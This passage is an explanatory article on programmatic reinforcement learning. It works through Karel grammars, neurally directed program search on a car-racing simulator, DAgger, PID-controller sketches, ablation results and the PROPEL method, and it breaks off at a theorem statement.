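# Searching for reinforcement learning policies written as programs, with a neural network as guide

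## What does it mean to write a policy as a program?

Programmatic reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for decision rules written as short computer programs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a computer learns by trial and error how to act, for example how to keep a pole upright or drive a simulated car, and the resulting rule is usually stored in the weights of a neural network. The programmatic version also uses trial and error, but the rule must be a program in a small language designed beforehand. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) formulated the general problem in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*.

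### Agents, rewards and policies

At each step, an agent receives an observation of its environment (such as sensor readings), chooses an action, and gets back a number called the reward together with the next observation. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Many papers discount the return by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Starting positions vary by chance, and often the effects of actions do too, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, which they estimate by averaging over several runs, or rollouts.

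The formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process. The world's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action, and the agent sees an observation that may leave out much of the state.

In CartPole, a standard beginner's task, a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged on top. The agent observes four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right. A neural policy feeds these numbers through layers of weighted sums and produces a probability for each push. To train it, a policy gradient method estimates how to change each weight to raise the expected return, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. This works well, but Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, criticizes the resulting policies on four grounds: people find them hard to interpret, automated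 tools struggle to prove anything about them, the random starting weights can determine whether training succeeds, and designers have no good way to build in what they already know about the task.

On the same task Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, obtained a policy that fits on a few lines:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0:
    Left
else:
    Right
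```

The program reaches the maximum score of 500, and a reader can check by hand what it does. Suppose the cart is at rest in the middle of the track, and a lean to the right counts as positive. If the pole leans right by 0.05 radians, about three degrees, the sum is −0.16 − 0.33 = −0.49 and the program pushes right, which moves the cart back under the pole. If the pole leans left by the same amount, the sum is +0.17 and the program pushes left. A reader can also see that the program, oddly, pushes right even when the pole is perfectly upright and motionless.

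### A language and its grammar

The designer of a domain-specific language (DSL) determines which policies a search can find. Designers usually define a DSL with a context-free grammar, which is a list of rewriting rules. A nonterminal is a placeholder for a missing piece of program, and a terminal is a symbol that can appear in the finished code. Each rule replaces a nonterminal with a sequence of terminals, nonterminals, or both. The language consists of every finished program the rules can produce from the starting symbol.

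Much of the research uses Karel the Robot, which began as an environment for teaching beginners to program. A robot moves on a grid with walls and can pick up or put down markers. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) uses the following grammar, shown here in slightly simplified notation, with vertical bars separating alternatives.

```
program     p := run(s)
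statement   s := while b: s | if b: s | if b: s else: s | repeat n: s | s; s | a
condition   b := h | not h
number      n := 0 | 1 | ... | 19
perception  h := frontIsClear | leftIsClear | rightIsClear
                 | markersPresent | noMarkersPresent
action      a := move | turnLeft | turnRight | putMarker | pickMarker
```

The language has no variables or subroutines. The robot can sense the world only through five perceptions, each true or false. With these it can detect a wall next to it or a marker under it, but nothing farther away.

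To derive a program, start from `p`, which becomes `run(s)`. Replace `s` with `if b: s`, then `b` with `h` and `h` with `markersPresent`. Split the remaining statement with the rule `s; s`, turn both halves into actions, and fill in `pickMarker` and `move`. No nonterminals remain, so the program is complete: "if markersPresent then pickMarker, move". Its syntax tree records the same structure without the punctuation:

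```
run
└── if
    ├── markersPresent
    └── ;
        ├── pickMarker
        └── move
```

On a square with a marker, the robot picks up the marker and steps forward. On an empty square it does nothing, and the program ends. To keep going it needs a loop, which gives the policy memory. In the middle of an empty room, the program `while noMarkersPresent: turnLeft; move` first returns `turnLeft` and then `move`, even though all five perceptions are the same before and after the turn. The actions differ because the program has reached a different place in its code. Carvalho and colleagues treat a pointer to that place as the policy's internal state. The policy takes an observation and a pointer, and returns an action and a new pointer. The CartPole program has no such memory, because it starts again from the top at every step. A decision tree consists only of nested if-else questions, so it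 cannot repeat a behaviour on its own.

Two sets of tasks recur in this literature. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first six tasks below. The last four are from a later, harder set. The descriptions follow Carvalho and colleagues.

| Task | Grid | What the robot must do | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
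| StairClimber | 12×12 | Reach a marker on a staircase | 1 for success, −1 for leaving the stairs |
| Maze | 8×8 | Reach a marker in a random maze | 1 for success |
| TopOff | 12×12 | Add a marker to every marker in the bottom row | Share topped off |
| FourCorners | 12×12 | Put one marker in each corner | Share of corners |
| Harvester | 8×8 | Pick up a marker from every cell | Share picked up |
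| CleanHouse | 14×22 | Pick up ten markers along the walls of a house | Share picked up |
| DoorKey | 8×8 | Pick up a marker to open a door, then reach a goal behind it | 0.5 for each stage |
| OneStroke | 8×8 | Visit every cell without entering any twice | Share visited |
| Seeder | 8×8 | Put one marker in every empty cell | Share filled |
| Snake | 8×8 | Collect 20 markers without hitting a growing tail | Share collected |

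### Architecture and parameters

The CartPole program also differs from the Karel program in that it contains real-valued parameters. In *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020) define a program as a pair $(\alpha, \theta)$, where the architecture $\alpha$ is the discrete structure generated by the grammar and $\theta$ is a vector of real numbers inside it. In the CartPole program, the architecture is "if a weighted sum exceeds zero then Left else Right", and $\theta$ holds the five numbers. An architecture that still contains nonterminals is partial, and it represents all the programs that could complete it.

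A Karel program is fully specified by its architecture, the grammar rules chosen to build it. Even the count in a `repeat` is a choice among twenty rules. Hu and colleagues note that searching over architectures is enough when perceptions are fixed, as Karel's are, but that in continuous control, where a policy has to branch on velocities and angles, the method must also fit the numbers in the program.

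The number of possible architectures grows quickly with program length. Karel has five actions, so a sequence of seven, with no branch or loop, already allows 5⁷ = 78,125 programs, and Carvalho and colleagues let programs run to 45 symbols. Many of these programs behave identically, as `repeat 2: move` and `move; move` do, a problem that Trivedi and colleagues call program aliasing.

### Why anyone would want a program

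Proponents give several reasons for writing policies as programs, and evidence could overturn any of them. One is that people can read the programs. Verma and colleagues say that the programming language characterizes what they "consider 'interpretable'", so the designer decides what counts as readable before anyone has tried to read a program. Readability also depends on size. The experiments in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which searches for scheduling policies, limit program depth to four because people struggle to follow large programs, even though deeper ones make stronger policies in theory.

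If people can read a program, they may also be able to repair it. Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts to edit programs that fell short on three Karel tasks. Three edits raised the mean reward by 97.1 percent, and five edits raised it by 125 percent. These programs had room to improve, so the percentages are little guide to how much editing would help a good one.

Programs can also be easier to verify. Symbolic verification tools can prove that a property holds for every input, while testing covers only some, and they work better on a few lines of arithmetic and branching than on a large network. But a proof about the program alone doesn't establish how the world will respond to it, which requires a model of the world as well.

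The last claim is that programs generalize better to situations unlike those in training. Researchers dispute this. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) attributes some of the generalization in Karel to the narrow set of perceptions, and a designer could restrict a neural network's inputs in the same way.

### The search problem

Once the language is fixed the problem is easy to state. Let $\Pi_{\text{DSL}}$ be the set of programs the grammar can produce, and let $g(s_0, \rho)$ be the return when program $\rho$ runs from the starting state $s_0$. The task is to find

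$$\rho^* = \arg\max_{\rho \in \Pi_{\text{DSL}}} \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[g(s_0, \rho)\right].$$

A designer who knows roughly what the program should look like can add a sketch, which restricts the grammar so that the search covers only programs with that rough shape. The objective is the usual one in reinforcement learning, except that the policy must obey a grammar, and this requirement makes the problem difficult.

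Policy gradient methods depend on small changes having small effects. A small change to one weight in a network slightly shifts the action probabilities and therefore the expected return, and the slope of the return shows which way to adjust the weight. A program has no intermediate values between `move` and `turnLeft`, so there is no slope to follow. A small edit to the program's text can also change its behaviour greatly. `while noMarkersPresent: move` walks the robot forward until it finds a marker, but without the "no", a robot on an empty square never takes a step.

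Carvalho and colleagues give two DoorKey programs that look similar but have very different returns. Both begin with almost the same loop, in which the robot wanders until it stands on the marker that opens the door. One program then has the robot pick up the marker and look for the goal, and it scores 0.9375. The other has the robot walk off without the marker, and it scores −0.5. The programs differ by more than one symbol, but a search that used resemblance to predict returns would still be badly wrong about them.

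Numerical parameters bring a milder form of the same difficulty. In the CartPole program a tiny change to a weight leaves the action as it was, except in states where the sum is close to zero, and there the action flips outright. Shah and colleagues get round this by replacing the hard branch with a blend,

$$\sigma(\beta c)\cdot \text{then} + \left(1-\sigma(\beta c)\right)\cdot \text{else},$$

where $c$ is the value the condition compares with zero, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how steep it is. The numbers inside the program then have usable gradients. The choice between an `if` and a `while` remains as discrete as before, and for languages with loops researchers have mostly fallen back on combinatorial search: propose programs, run them, keep the better ones.

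### Learning from an expert

The return also provides little guidance for such a search, because it is a single number for a whole episode and doesn't show which symbol caused a low return. Imitation learning offers a denser signal. If a good policy, called the expert, already exists, one can record the states it visits and the actions it takes there, then fit a new policy to reproduce those actions. This basic form of imitation learning is called behavioural cloning.

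A well-known flaw of learning from recordings of a good driver is that mistakes can compound. An imperfect copy of the driver will eventually drift towards the wall, and the recordings don't show how to get away from it because the good driver was never near it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each step adds a cost of at most 1, the learner's extra cost over $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$ that is 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

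Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Let the expert act, and store each state it visits with the action it chose.
2. Fit a policy to the stored data.
3. Roll out that policy and note the states it reaches, including those it reached by mistake.
4. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to the data and refit the policy on everything so far.
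6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and at the end keep the policy that does best on validation.

A variant of DAgger lets the expert take some of the actions during early rollouts, when a poor learner would otherwise spend its time in irrelevant states. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. The loop improves on plain behavioural cloning because the learner trains on the states it actually reaches.

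Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds some policy in the sequence has an extra cost of at most about $uT\epsilon_N$, plus a constant. Here $u$ bounds the extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy in the allowed class, measured over all the rounds. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. In the worst case, $u$ itself grows with $T$ and the advantage over plain cloning disappears.

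That last term matters for programs because $\epsilon_N$ stays large, no matter how many rounds one runs, if the language cannot express what the expert does. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss and a learner that finds the best fit to the data each time, and a search through discrete programs generally satisfies neither assumption. Program searches can therefore use the DAgger procedure, but its guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

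The procedure also needs an expert to answer thousands of questions about situations the expert would never have got into. Few people would tolerate this, but a trained neural policy can answer the questions with little compute. Verma and colleagues used one as the expert in neurally directed program search, the method they proposed in 2018.

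## How can a trained neural network guide the search for a program?

Neurally directed program search (NDPS) starts from a neural policy that already performs well and looks for a program that behaves like it. Verma and colleagues tested the method mainly on a car-racing simulator. They first trained a network to drive, then searched for short programs that would steer and accelerate much as the network did. They call the network the oracle because the search can query it at any time for the action it would take given a sequence of sensor readings.

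### The racing simulator

The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS) is an open-source racing game that AI researchers often use to test controllers. The full game has up to 89 sensors, and a controller must set the accelerator, brake, clutch, gear and steering, and plan pit stops. Verma and colleagues used the simpler practice mode, which removes race strategy. Their policies take 29 sensor readings and output two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration.

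*Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) documents the sensors for a competition built on the same simulator. TrackPos gives the car's position across the track, from −1 at the right edge through 0 on the centre line to +1 at the left edge. RPM gives the engine speed. Nineteen range finders measure the distance to the edge of the track in different directions, up to 200 metres. The gas pedal takes values from 0 (no gas) to 1 (full gas), and steering runs from −1 (full right) to +1 (full left). The simulator updates the race every 20 milliseconds of simulated time.

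To train the oracle, Verma and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a policy gradient method for actions that are real numbers. The reward at each step depends on the car's speed, direction and position. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* gives it as

$$V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the speed along the car's own axis, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the car's distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track. The other two penalize sideways movement and driving away from the centre, and both penalties grow with speed.

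Each track is a separate environment with its own oracle and programs. The main experiments used an easy track, CG-Speedway-1, and a harder one, Aalborg.

### PID controllers and the sketch

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller keeps a measured quantity near a target by adding up three corrections. For example, suppose a car is doing 95 km/h with its cruise control set to 100. The proportional term adds throttle in proportion to the present error of 5 km/h. On a long hill, this term alone might hold the car at a steady 97, so the integral term adds up past errors and increases the throttle the longer the gap lasts. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. It reduces the throttle when the car is approaching 100 quickly, which reduces overshoot.

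In the form that NDPS uses, the controller's output at step $t$ is

$$a_t = c_1(\epsilon - o_t) + c_2\sum_{j=t-4}^{t}(\epsilon - o_j) + c_3(o_{t-1} - o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the latest reading from one sensor, $\epsilon$ is the target for that sensor, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are weights. The sum covers only the last five readings, so that old errors drop out instead of piling up.

The general policy language has constants, arithmetic and logical operators, and two ways to look at the history of readings. `peek(h, -1)` returns the latest reading in history `h`, and `peek(h, -2)` returns the one before it. `fold(+, h)` adds up the recent readings. Very few programs in this language would drive a car, so Verma and colleagues narrowed it with a sketch:

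```
P ::= peek(target - h_i, -1)
I ::= fold(+, target - h_i)
D ::= peek(h_i, -2) - peek(h_i, -1)
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
B ::= c0 + c1*peek(h_1, -1) + ... + ck*peek(h_m, -1) > 0
        | B or B | B and B
E ::= C | if B then E else E
```

A program `E` is either a single PID controller `C` or an if-statement that chooses between smaller programs. The condition `B` compares a weighted sum of current readings with zero, and may combine several such comparisons.

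This sketch is based on the assumption that good driving can come from switching between PID controllers. The search chooses the sensor for each controller, the weights, and the conditions for switching. It is less clear whether the target is fixed or learned. Verma and colleagues describe it as a known constant, although their acceleration programs have a different target in each branch. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) treat it as another parameter to learn.

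### The search step by step

For one track, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the neural oracle.
2. Let the oracle drive one lap, and record its sensor readings and actions.
3. Generate a pool of programs that imitate those actions closely. Run each one in the simulator and keep the program with the highest reward.
4. Drive a lap with the current program, ask the oracle what it would have done at each point, and add the answers to the recorded data.
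5. List program templates that resemble the current program, fit the numbers in each, and take the program that comes closest to the oracle on all the data so far.
6. Drive a lap with the new program. If the reward has gone up, return to step 4. If not, stop and output the previous program.

Closeness in step 5 has an exact meaning. Let $e_{\mathcal N}$ be the oracle, $e$ a program and $\mathcal H$ the set of recorded histories. The distance between them is

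$$d(e_{\mathcal N}, e) = \sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\lVert e(h) - e_{\mathcal N}(h)\rVert,$$

with ordinary Euclidean distance between the two outputs. If the oracle steers 0.10 and accelerates 0.60 where the program steers 0.13 and accelerates 0.56, that history adds 0.05 to the total.

Step 4, which Verma and colleagues call input augmentation, comes from DAgger. It adds the oracle's corrections for situations that only the program gets into, such as being about to hit a wall.

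NDPS differs from DAgger in how it fits the data. It considers only programs structurally similar to the current one, rather than seeking the best fit in the whole language. It stops the first time the reward fails to rise, so it cannot pass through a worse program to reach a better one. Verma and colleagues report that its performance is quite sensitive to the starting program, which is why step 3 tests a pool of programs in the simulator before choosing one.

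### Why imitation is the easier objective

The aim is still a high return, but Verma and colleagues give two reasons for using the oracle rather than searching directly for the program with the highest return. The return adds up rewards over a long run, and it varies irregularly from one program to its neighbours.

Imitation gives the search much more feedback per lap. The oracle takes 109.66 seconds to lap Aalborg and updates its controls every 20 milliseconds, so it makes nearly 5,500 decisions. A recording of the lap contains the oracle's action for each decision, so the search can measure where a program's actions differ from the oracle's and by how much. It can also score a new program on the stored sensor readings without driving another lap.

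The distance also changes more gradually than the return. A slightly larger steering weight shifts each output a little, so the distance changes by a similarly small amount, except where a condition flips. As the weight increases, the return may stay the same for a while and then change enormously once the car starts to clip a wall.

Imitation also has a drawback, because the distance counts every history equally. An error of 0.05 on a straight is probably harmless, while the same error in a tight bend might put the car off the track. So a program could be closer to the oracle on average but drive worse. NDPS guards against this by using the return to choose the starting program and to decide when to stop. Verma (2019) also notes, in *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*, that the oracle's trajectories only guide the search, whereas ordinary imitation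 learning tries to match the expert perfectly.

### Templates and numbers

Step 5 separates a program's architecture from its parameters. The search first replaces the numbers in the current program with unknowns. Then it replaces some parts of the program with new ones built from the sketch's rules, trying shorter expressions first. For instance, if the current program switches controllers according to TrackPos, the search could produce a template that switches according to speed, or one with no switch.

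Each template then needs values for its parameters, which Verma and colleagues choose using Bayesian optimization. This technique tries a few settings, builds a statistical model of how the distance depends on the parameters, and uses the model to pick the next setting. It favours settings where the predicted distance is low or the prediction is very uncertain. It needs no gradients, so it can handle the if-statements, and it works best with a modest number of parameters.

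Verma and colleagues also tried a logic-based alternative that uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which determine whether formulas containing arithmetic can be true. Each recorded history becomes a constraint that the program's output must match the oracle's to within a fixed error. Because the oracle is imperfect, the solver doesn't have to satisfy every constraint. Each constraint has a weight, and the solver maximizes the total weight of those it satisfies. This method scales badly when actions are continuous, so they used only Bayesian optimization for racing. They compared the two methods on three small control tasks with two or three possible actions.

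| Task | Score that counts as solved | Neural oracle | NDPS with SMT | NDPS with Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | none set | −63.17 | −84.16 | −127.21 |
| CartPole | 195 | 197.53 | 183.15 | 143.21 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −84.73 | −108.06 | −143.86 |

On MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the choice of fitting method determines whether the program solves the task. CartPole episodes here are capped at 200 steps, and neither version of NDPS reaches the required 195. The published CartPole program adds up the cart's recent positions, subtracts the pole's angular velocity, and pushes left or right depending on the sign of the result, without using the pole's angle. In a longer version of the task, a later method's weighted sum of all four readings balanced the pole for all 500 steps, so programs this short can do much better than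 NDPS did.

### A program worked by hand

Here is the acceleration program that NDPS found for Aalborg, rewritten slightly for readability. Engine speed runs on a scale from 0 to 1.

```
if 0.001 - peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0 and 0.001 + peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0:
    3.97 * peek(0.44 - RPM, -1)
      + 0.01 * fold(+, 0.44 - RPM)
      + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
else:
    3.97 * peek(0.40 - RPM, -1)
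      + 0.01 * fold(+, 0.40 - RPM)
      + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
```

The condition holds when TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001. Both branches are PID controllers for engine speed, with a target of 0.44 near the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere.

Suppose TrackPos is 0.0005 and the last five engine readings, oldest first, are 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.43. Both comparisons are positive (0.0005 and 0.0015), so the first branch applies. The second column below shows its three terms, and the third shows what the other branch would produce from the same readings.

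| Term | Target 0.44 | Target 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3.97 × 0.01 = 0.0397 | 3.97 × (−0.03) = −0.1191 |
| Integral | 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.0012 | 0.01 × (−0.08) = −0.0008 |
| Derivative | 48.79 × (−0.01) = −0.4879 | 48.79 × (−0.01) = −0.4879 |
| Output | −0.447 | −0.608 |

The derivative term outweighs the other terms in both columns, even though engine speed rose by only 0.01 since the previous reading. Engine speed would have to be about 0.12 away from its target to produce a proportional term of the same size. In practice, the program mostly reduces the throttle when engine speed rises and increases it when engine speed falls.

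Verma and colleagues note that the simulator clips actions to fixed ranges. Clipping to the range that Loiacono and colleagues give for the gas pedal sets both outputs to 0, so the car gets no gas whichever branch applies.

At other times the branches differ, but always by the same amount. They share all three weights, so changing the target from 0.40 to 0.44 adds 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04, or about 0.16, to the output, whatever the engine readings are. If the engine holds steady at 0.42, the first branch presses the pedal to 0.08 and the second doesn't press it. The if-statement therefore only adds a little gas when the car is on the centre line. The car has to be very close to the line to get it, because the band from −0.001 to 0.001 covers a thousandth of the track's width, or one centimetre on a track ten metres wide.

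The steering program for Aalborg is a single PID controller with no if-statement. It keeps TrackPos at 0, using proportional, integral and derivative weights of 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. If four readings of 0.10 are followed by one of 0.11, the car is left of centre and drifting further left. The three terms are then −0.107, −0.026 and −0.500, which sum to −0.63, a firm turn to the right.

Together the two programs use only TrackPos and RPM. The network they imitate has three hidden layers of 600 nodes each, and if those layers are fully connected, the links between them alone have 720,000 weights. A reader can also see that neither program uses a range finder, so the car cannot slow down for a bend before reaching it. It can only hold a moderate engine speed and correct its position after it begins to drift, which probably explains much of the time it loses on a track with many turns.

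### What each part of the method contributes

Verma and colleagues tested which parts of NDPS matter by rerunning the search with one part removed at a time. Lap times are averages over a three-lap race, rewards are averages per time step, and "timeout" means that twelve hours of search produced no program that could complete the race.

| Agent | CG-Speedway-1 lap | Reward | Aalborg lap | Reward |
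|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural policy (the oracle) | 54.27 s | 118.39 | 1:49.66 | 71.23 |
| Search without an oracle | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | timeout | – |
| NDPS without input augmentation | timeout | – | timeout | – |
| NDPS without the sketch | timeout | – | timeout | – |
| NDPS without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| Full NDPS | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |

Even the full method performs worse than its oracle on both tracks. Its laps are 13 percent slower on the easy track and 45 percent slower on Aalborg, the hard one. Its rewards are less than 3 percent lower on the easy track and 23 percent lower on Aalborg.

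The oracle helps a lot, but only when combined with input augmentation. A search with no oracle found a program that completed the easy track in just over two minutes. With an oracle but no augmentation, the search found no program that could finish a lap. Using only recordings of good driving was thus worse than using no expert, an unusually stark case of the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues describe for behavioural cloning.

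Removing the sketch was just as damaging. Without it, the search has to cover the entire policy language, where Verma and colleagues say the chance of finding a good program is extremely low. So a good deal of the driving skill came from the designers. They supplied the form of the controller, which engineers had refined over many decades, and left the search to adapt it to the track. This is a reasonable use of expert knowledge, but we can infer little from the result about how NDPS would do on a task for which nobody could write such a sketch.

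If-statements mattered little. Without them, laps on the easy track took 0.04 seconds longer. Verma and colleagues treat any difference under one second as a tie, since different starting positions can produce it. On Aalborg, laps without if-statements took about 6 seconds, or 4 percent, longer, which is a real difference but a small one compared with the 49-second gap between NDPS and its oracle.

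These figures agree with the worked example. Most of the performance comes from a PID controller on a well-chosen sensor with well-fitted weights, and the if-statement adds a minor adjustment. When two programs have equal lap times, NDPS is supposed to keep the one with fewer if-statements. Its acceleration program for the easy track still has one, with a band ten times narrower than the one in the Aalborg program. The version without if-statements came from a separate, restricted search, so perhaps the main search never found an equally good program without one.

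The ablation cannot show whether branching fails to help with driving or whether NDPS failed to find programs in which it helps. The sketch allowed conditions on any of the 29 sensors, and the search could nest up to five if-statements. These limits allow a program that releases the gas when a range finder detects a bend ahead, which might well be faster. The oracle's lead on Aalborg also makes it plausible that NDPS missed better programs.

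### Smoother driving and unreliable oracles

Programs drove more smoothly than the network by one measure. Verma and colleagues computed the standard deviation of all steering actions during a race and took lower values to mean smoother driving.

| Agent | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy | 0.5981 | 0.9008 |
| NDPS program | 0.1312 | 0.2483 |

If steering is limited to the range from −1 to 1, its standard deviation cannot exceed 1, so a value of 0.90 means the network spent most of the Aalborg race with the wheel near full lock in one direction or the other. The program steered far more gently, but the measure is rough. It captures how widely the steering angles spread and ignores their order, so slow, wide turns and rapid twitching can score the same. Verma and colleagues also plotted a stretch of the easy race, in which the program's steering is visibly more conservative.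 The programs also did better than the network on unfamiliar tracks and with blocked sensors, though it is disputed whether this is because they are programs.

All these results come from very few runs. *Common Benchmarks* reports that the data for NDPS cover three trained models. In 2019 Verma and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 random seeds per track and recorded the best lap of each race instead of the average. The median for NDPS on Aalborg was 163.25 seconds, reasonably close to the original 158.87. But 40 percent of the seeds ended in a crash, the same rate as for the neural policy. The two crash rates match on all five tracks, and on the hardest, Alpine 2, both reach 92 percent. The likely reason is that when training fails to produce a network that can finish a lap, the search has no good policy to imitate.

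Even a good oracle may be hard for a short program to imitate, because the oracle's driving may depend on many sensors at once, in ways that a few PID controllers cannot reproduce. NDPS finishes training the network before the search begins, so the network never adapts to the limits of the language. Verma and colleagues describe NDPS as a degenerate case of their 2019 method, which alternates between improving a policy with neural training and projecting the result back onto a program.

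## Can the neural network and the program be trained together?

Neurally directed program search (NDPS) searches for a program that imitates a fixed neural network, so if the network performs badly, the program usually does too. VIPER, which copies a fixed neural policy into a decision tree, has the same limitation.

Even a good network can mislead the search if the language cannot express the network's policy, a problem that *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* calls the representation gap. The program closest to the network might drive badly while a less similar one might drive well, but a search that only tries to imitate the network is not guided toward the better program. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, attribute the large performance gap between oracles and the programs that imitate them to how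 different the two kinds of policy are.

In 2019, Verma and colleagues proposed training the network around the current program, updating the program to match, and then repeating both steps. They call the method Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning (PROPEL). It first circulated in July 2019 as imitation-projected policy gradient.

### One round of PROPEL

PROPEL works with a mixed policy, which adds a neural correction to a program:

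$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the program, $f$ is the network, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the network's influence. If the program steers 0.20 to the left, the network outputs −0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the car steers 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 to the left. With this $\lambda$, the network can never change the steering by more than 0.1, provided its outputs stay between −1 and 1.

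The method minimizes the expected discounted cost, written $J$, which amounts to maximizing return if cost is negative reward. One round runs as follows:

1. Take the current program $\pi$ and a new network $f$ with random weights.
2. Train $f$ by policy gradient to reduce $J(\pi + \lambda f)$, leaving the program as it is.
3. Drive with the mixed policy and record what it observes and does.
4. Search for a program that reproduces those actions, using several rounds of DAgger with the mixed policy as the expert.
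5. Keep the resulting program as the new $\pi$, discard the network and begin the next round.

Step 4, the projection, can use any program search that can imitate an expert. For racing, Verma and colleagues used DDPG in step 2. They also kept the driving data from earlier rounds and computed the new mixed policy's actions in those old states, which required no extra driving.

This arrangement keeps the expert close to what the language can express, because each round of neural training starts from a program plus a small random correction, and $\lambda$ limits how large the correction can become. The arrangement also makes neural training steadier. Policy gradient methods estimate the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, and these estimates can vary widely. They vary less when a fixed controller determines most of each action.

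### Mirror descent

Verma and colleagues analyse PROPEL as a form of mirror descent, a family of methods for minimizing a function over a restricted set. Each iteration takes a gradient step ignoring the restriction, then moves to the nearest point in the set. In PROPEL, each point is a policy, and the restricted set is the set of programs in the language. You can't move gradually from one program to another within the language, but you can add a small correction to a program's output.

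"Nearest" needs a measure of distance. Mirror descent builds one from a bowl-shaped function $R$ (formally, a strongly convex function), and this measure is called the Bregman divergence:

$$D_R(u, v) = R(u) - R(v) - \langle \nabla R(v),\, u - v\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which for single numbers is ordinary multiplication. The divergence is the height at $u$ of $R$ above its tangent at $v$. Because $R$ curves upwards everywhere, this height is zero only when $u$ and $v$ are the same. For example, if $R(x) = \tfrac12 x^2$, $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, the divergence is 4.5 − 0.5 − 1 × 2 = 2, which is half the squared distance between 3 and 1.

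The same holds for policies. With $R(h) = \tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$ the divergence is $\tfrac12\lVert u - v\rVert^2$, and the two halves of an iteration become

$$h_t = \pi_{t-1} - \eta\nabla J(\pi_{t-1}), \qquad \pi_t = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert \pi - h_t\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the set of programs. This is ordinary projected gradient descent, and it is the version Verma and colleagues mainly use. The second half asks for the program whose actions differ least from those of $h_t$, so imitation learning can serve as the projection. Other choices of $R$ give other measures. Negative entropy, for instance, gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

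### Why several gradient steps come before each projection

In a toy language, each program multiplies one sensor reading $s$ by a constant $k$, which can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. If the loss is $(k - 1.4)^2$, the best policy overall has $k = 1.4$, but the best program has $k = 1.5$.

If the search starts from the program with $k = 1$, where the slope of the cost is −0.8, a gradient step with $\eta = 0.25$ moves $k$ to 1.2. The nearest program is still $k = 1$, so if a projection follows every step, the search returns to 1 each time and never improves.

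If we take two steps before projecting, the second starts at 1.2, where the slope is −0.4, and reaches 1.3. The nearest program is now $k = 1.5$, and the cost drops from 0.16 to 0.01. Another round moves from 1.5 to 1.45, then to 1.425, and projects back to 1.5. The search has therefore settled on the best program, and the remaining cost of 0.01 is the representation gap.

Verma and colleagues take several gradient steps per projection because a single step can be very small. In the toy case, a step has to get past the midpoint between two programs to have any effect. Projection is also a search that takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense to do it less often.

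Further training does not always help. Suppose the cost is $1.3 - k$ when $k$ is below 1.3 and $10(k - 1.3)$ when it is above, as might happen if a slightly stronger steering weight made the car hit a wall. Training from $k = 1$ until the cost stops falling reaches 1.3, but projecting to the nearest program gives 1.5, which raises the cost from the initial 0.3 to 2. The next round trains back down to 1.3 and projects to 1.5 again. The network finds the best policy both times, but the nearest program is much worse than the starting one.

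### What the theory guarantees

The main theorem concerns the programs $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ from $T$ rounds. If $\pi^*$ is the best program in the language, then with a suitable step size

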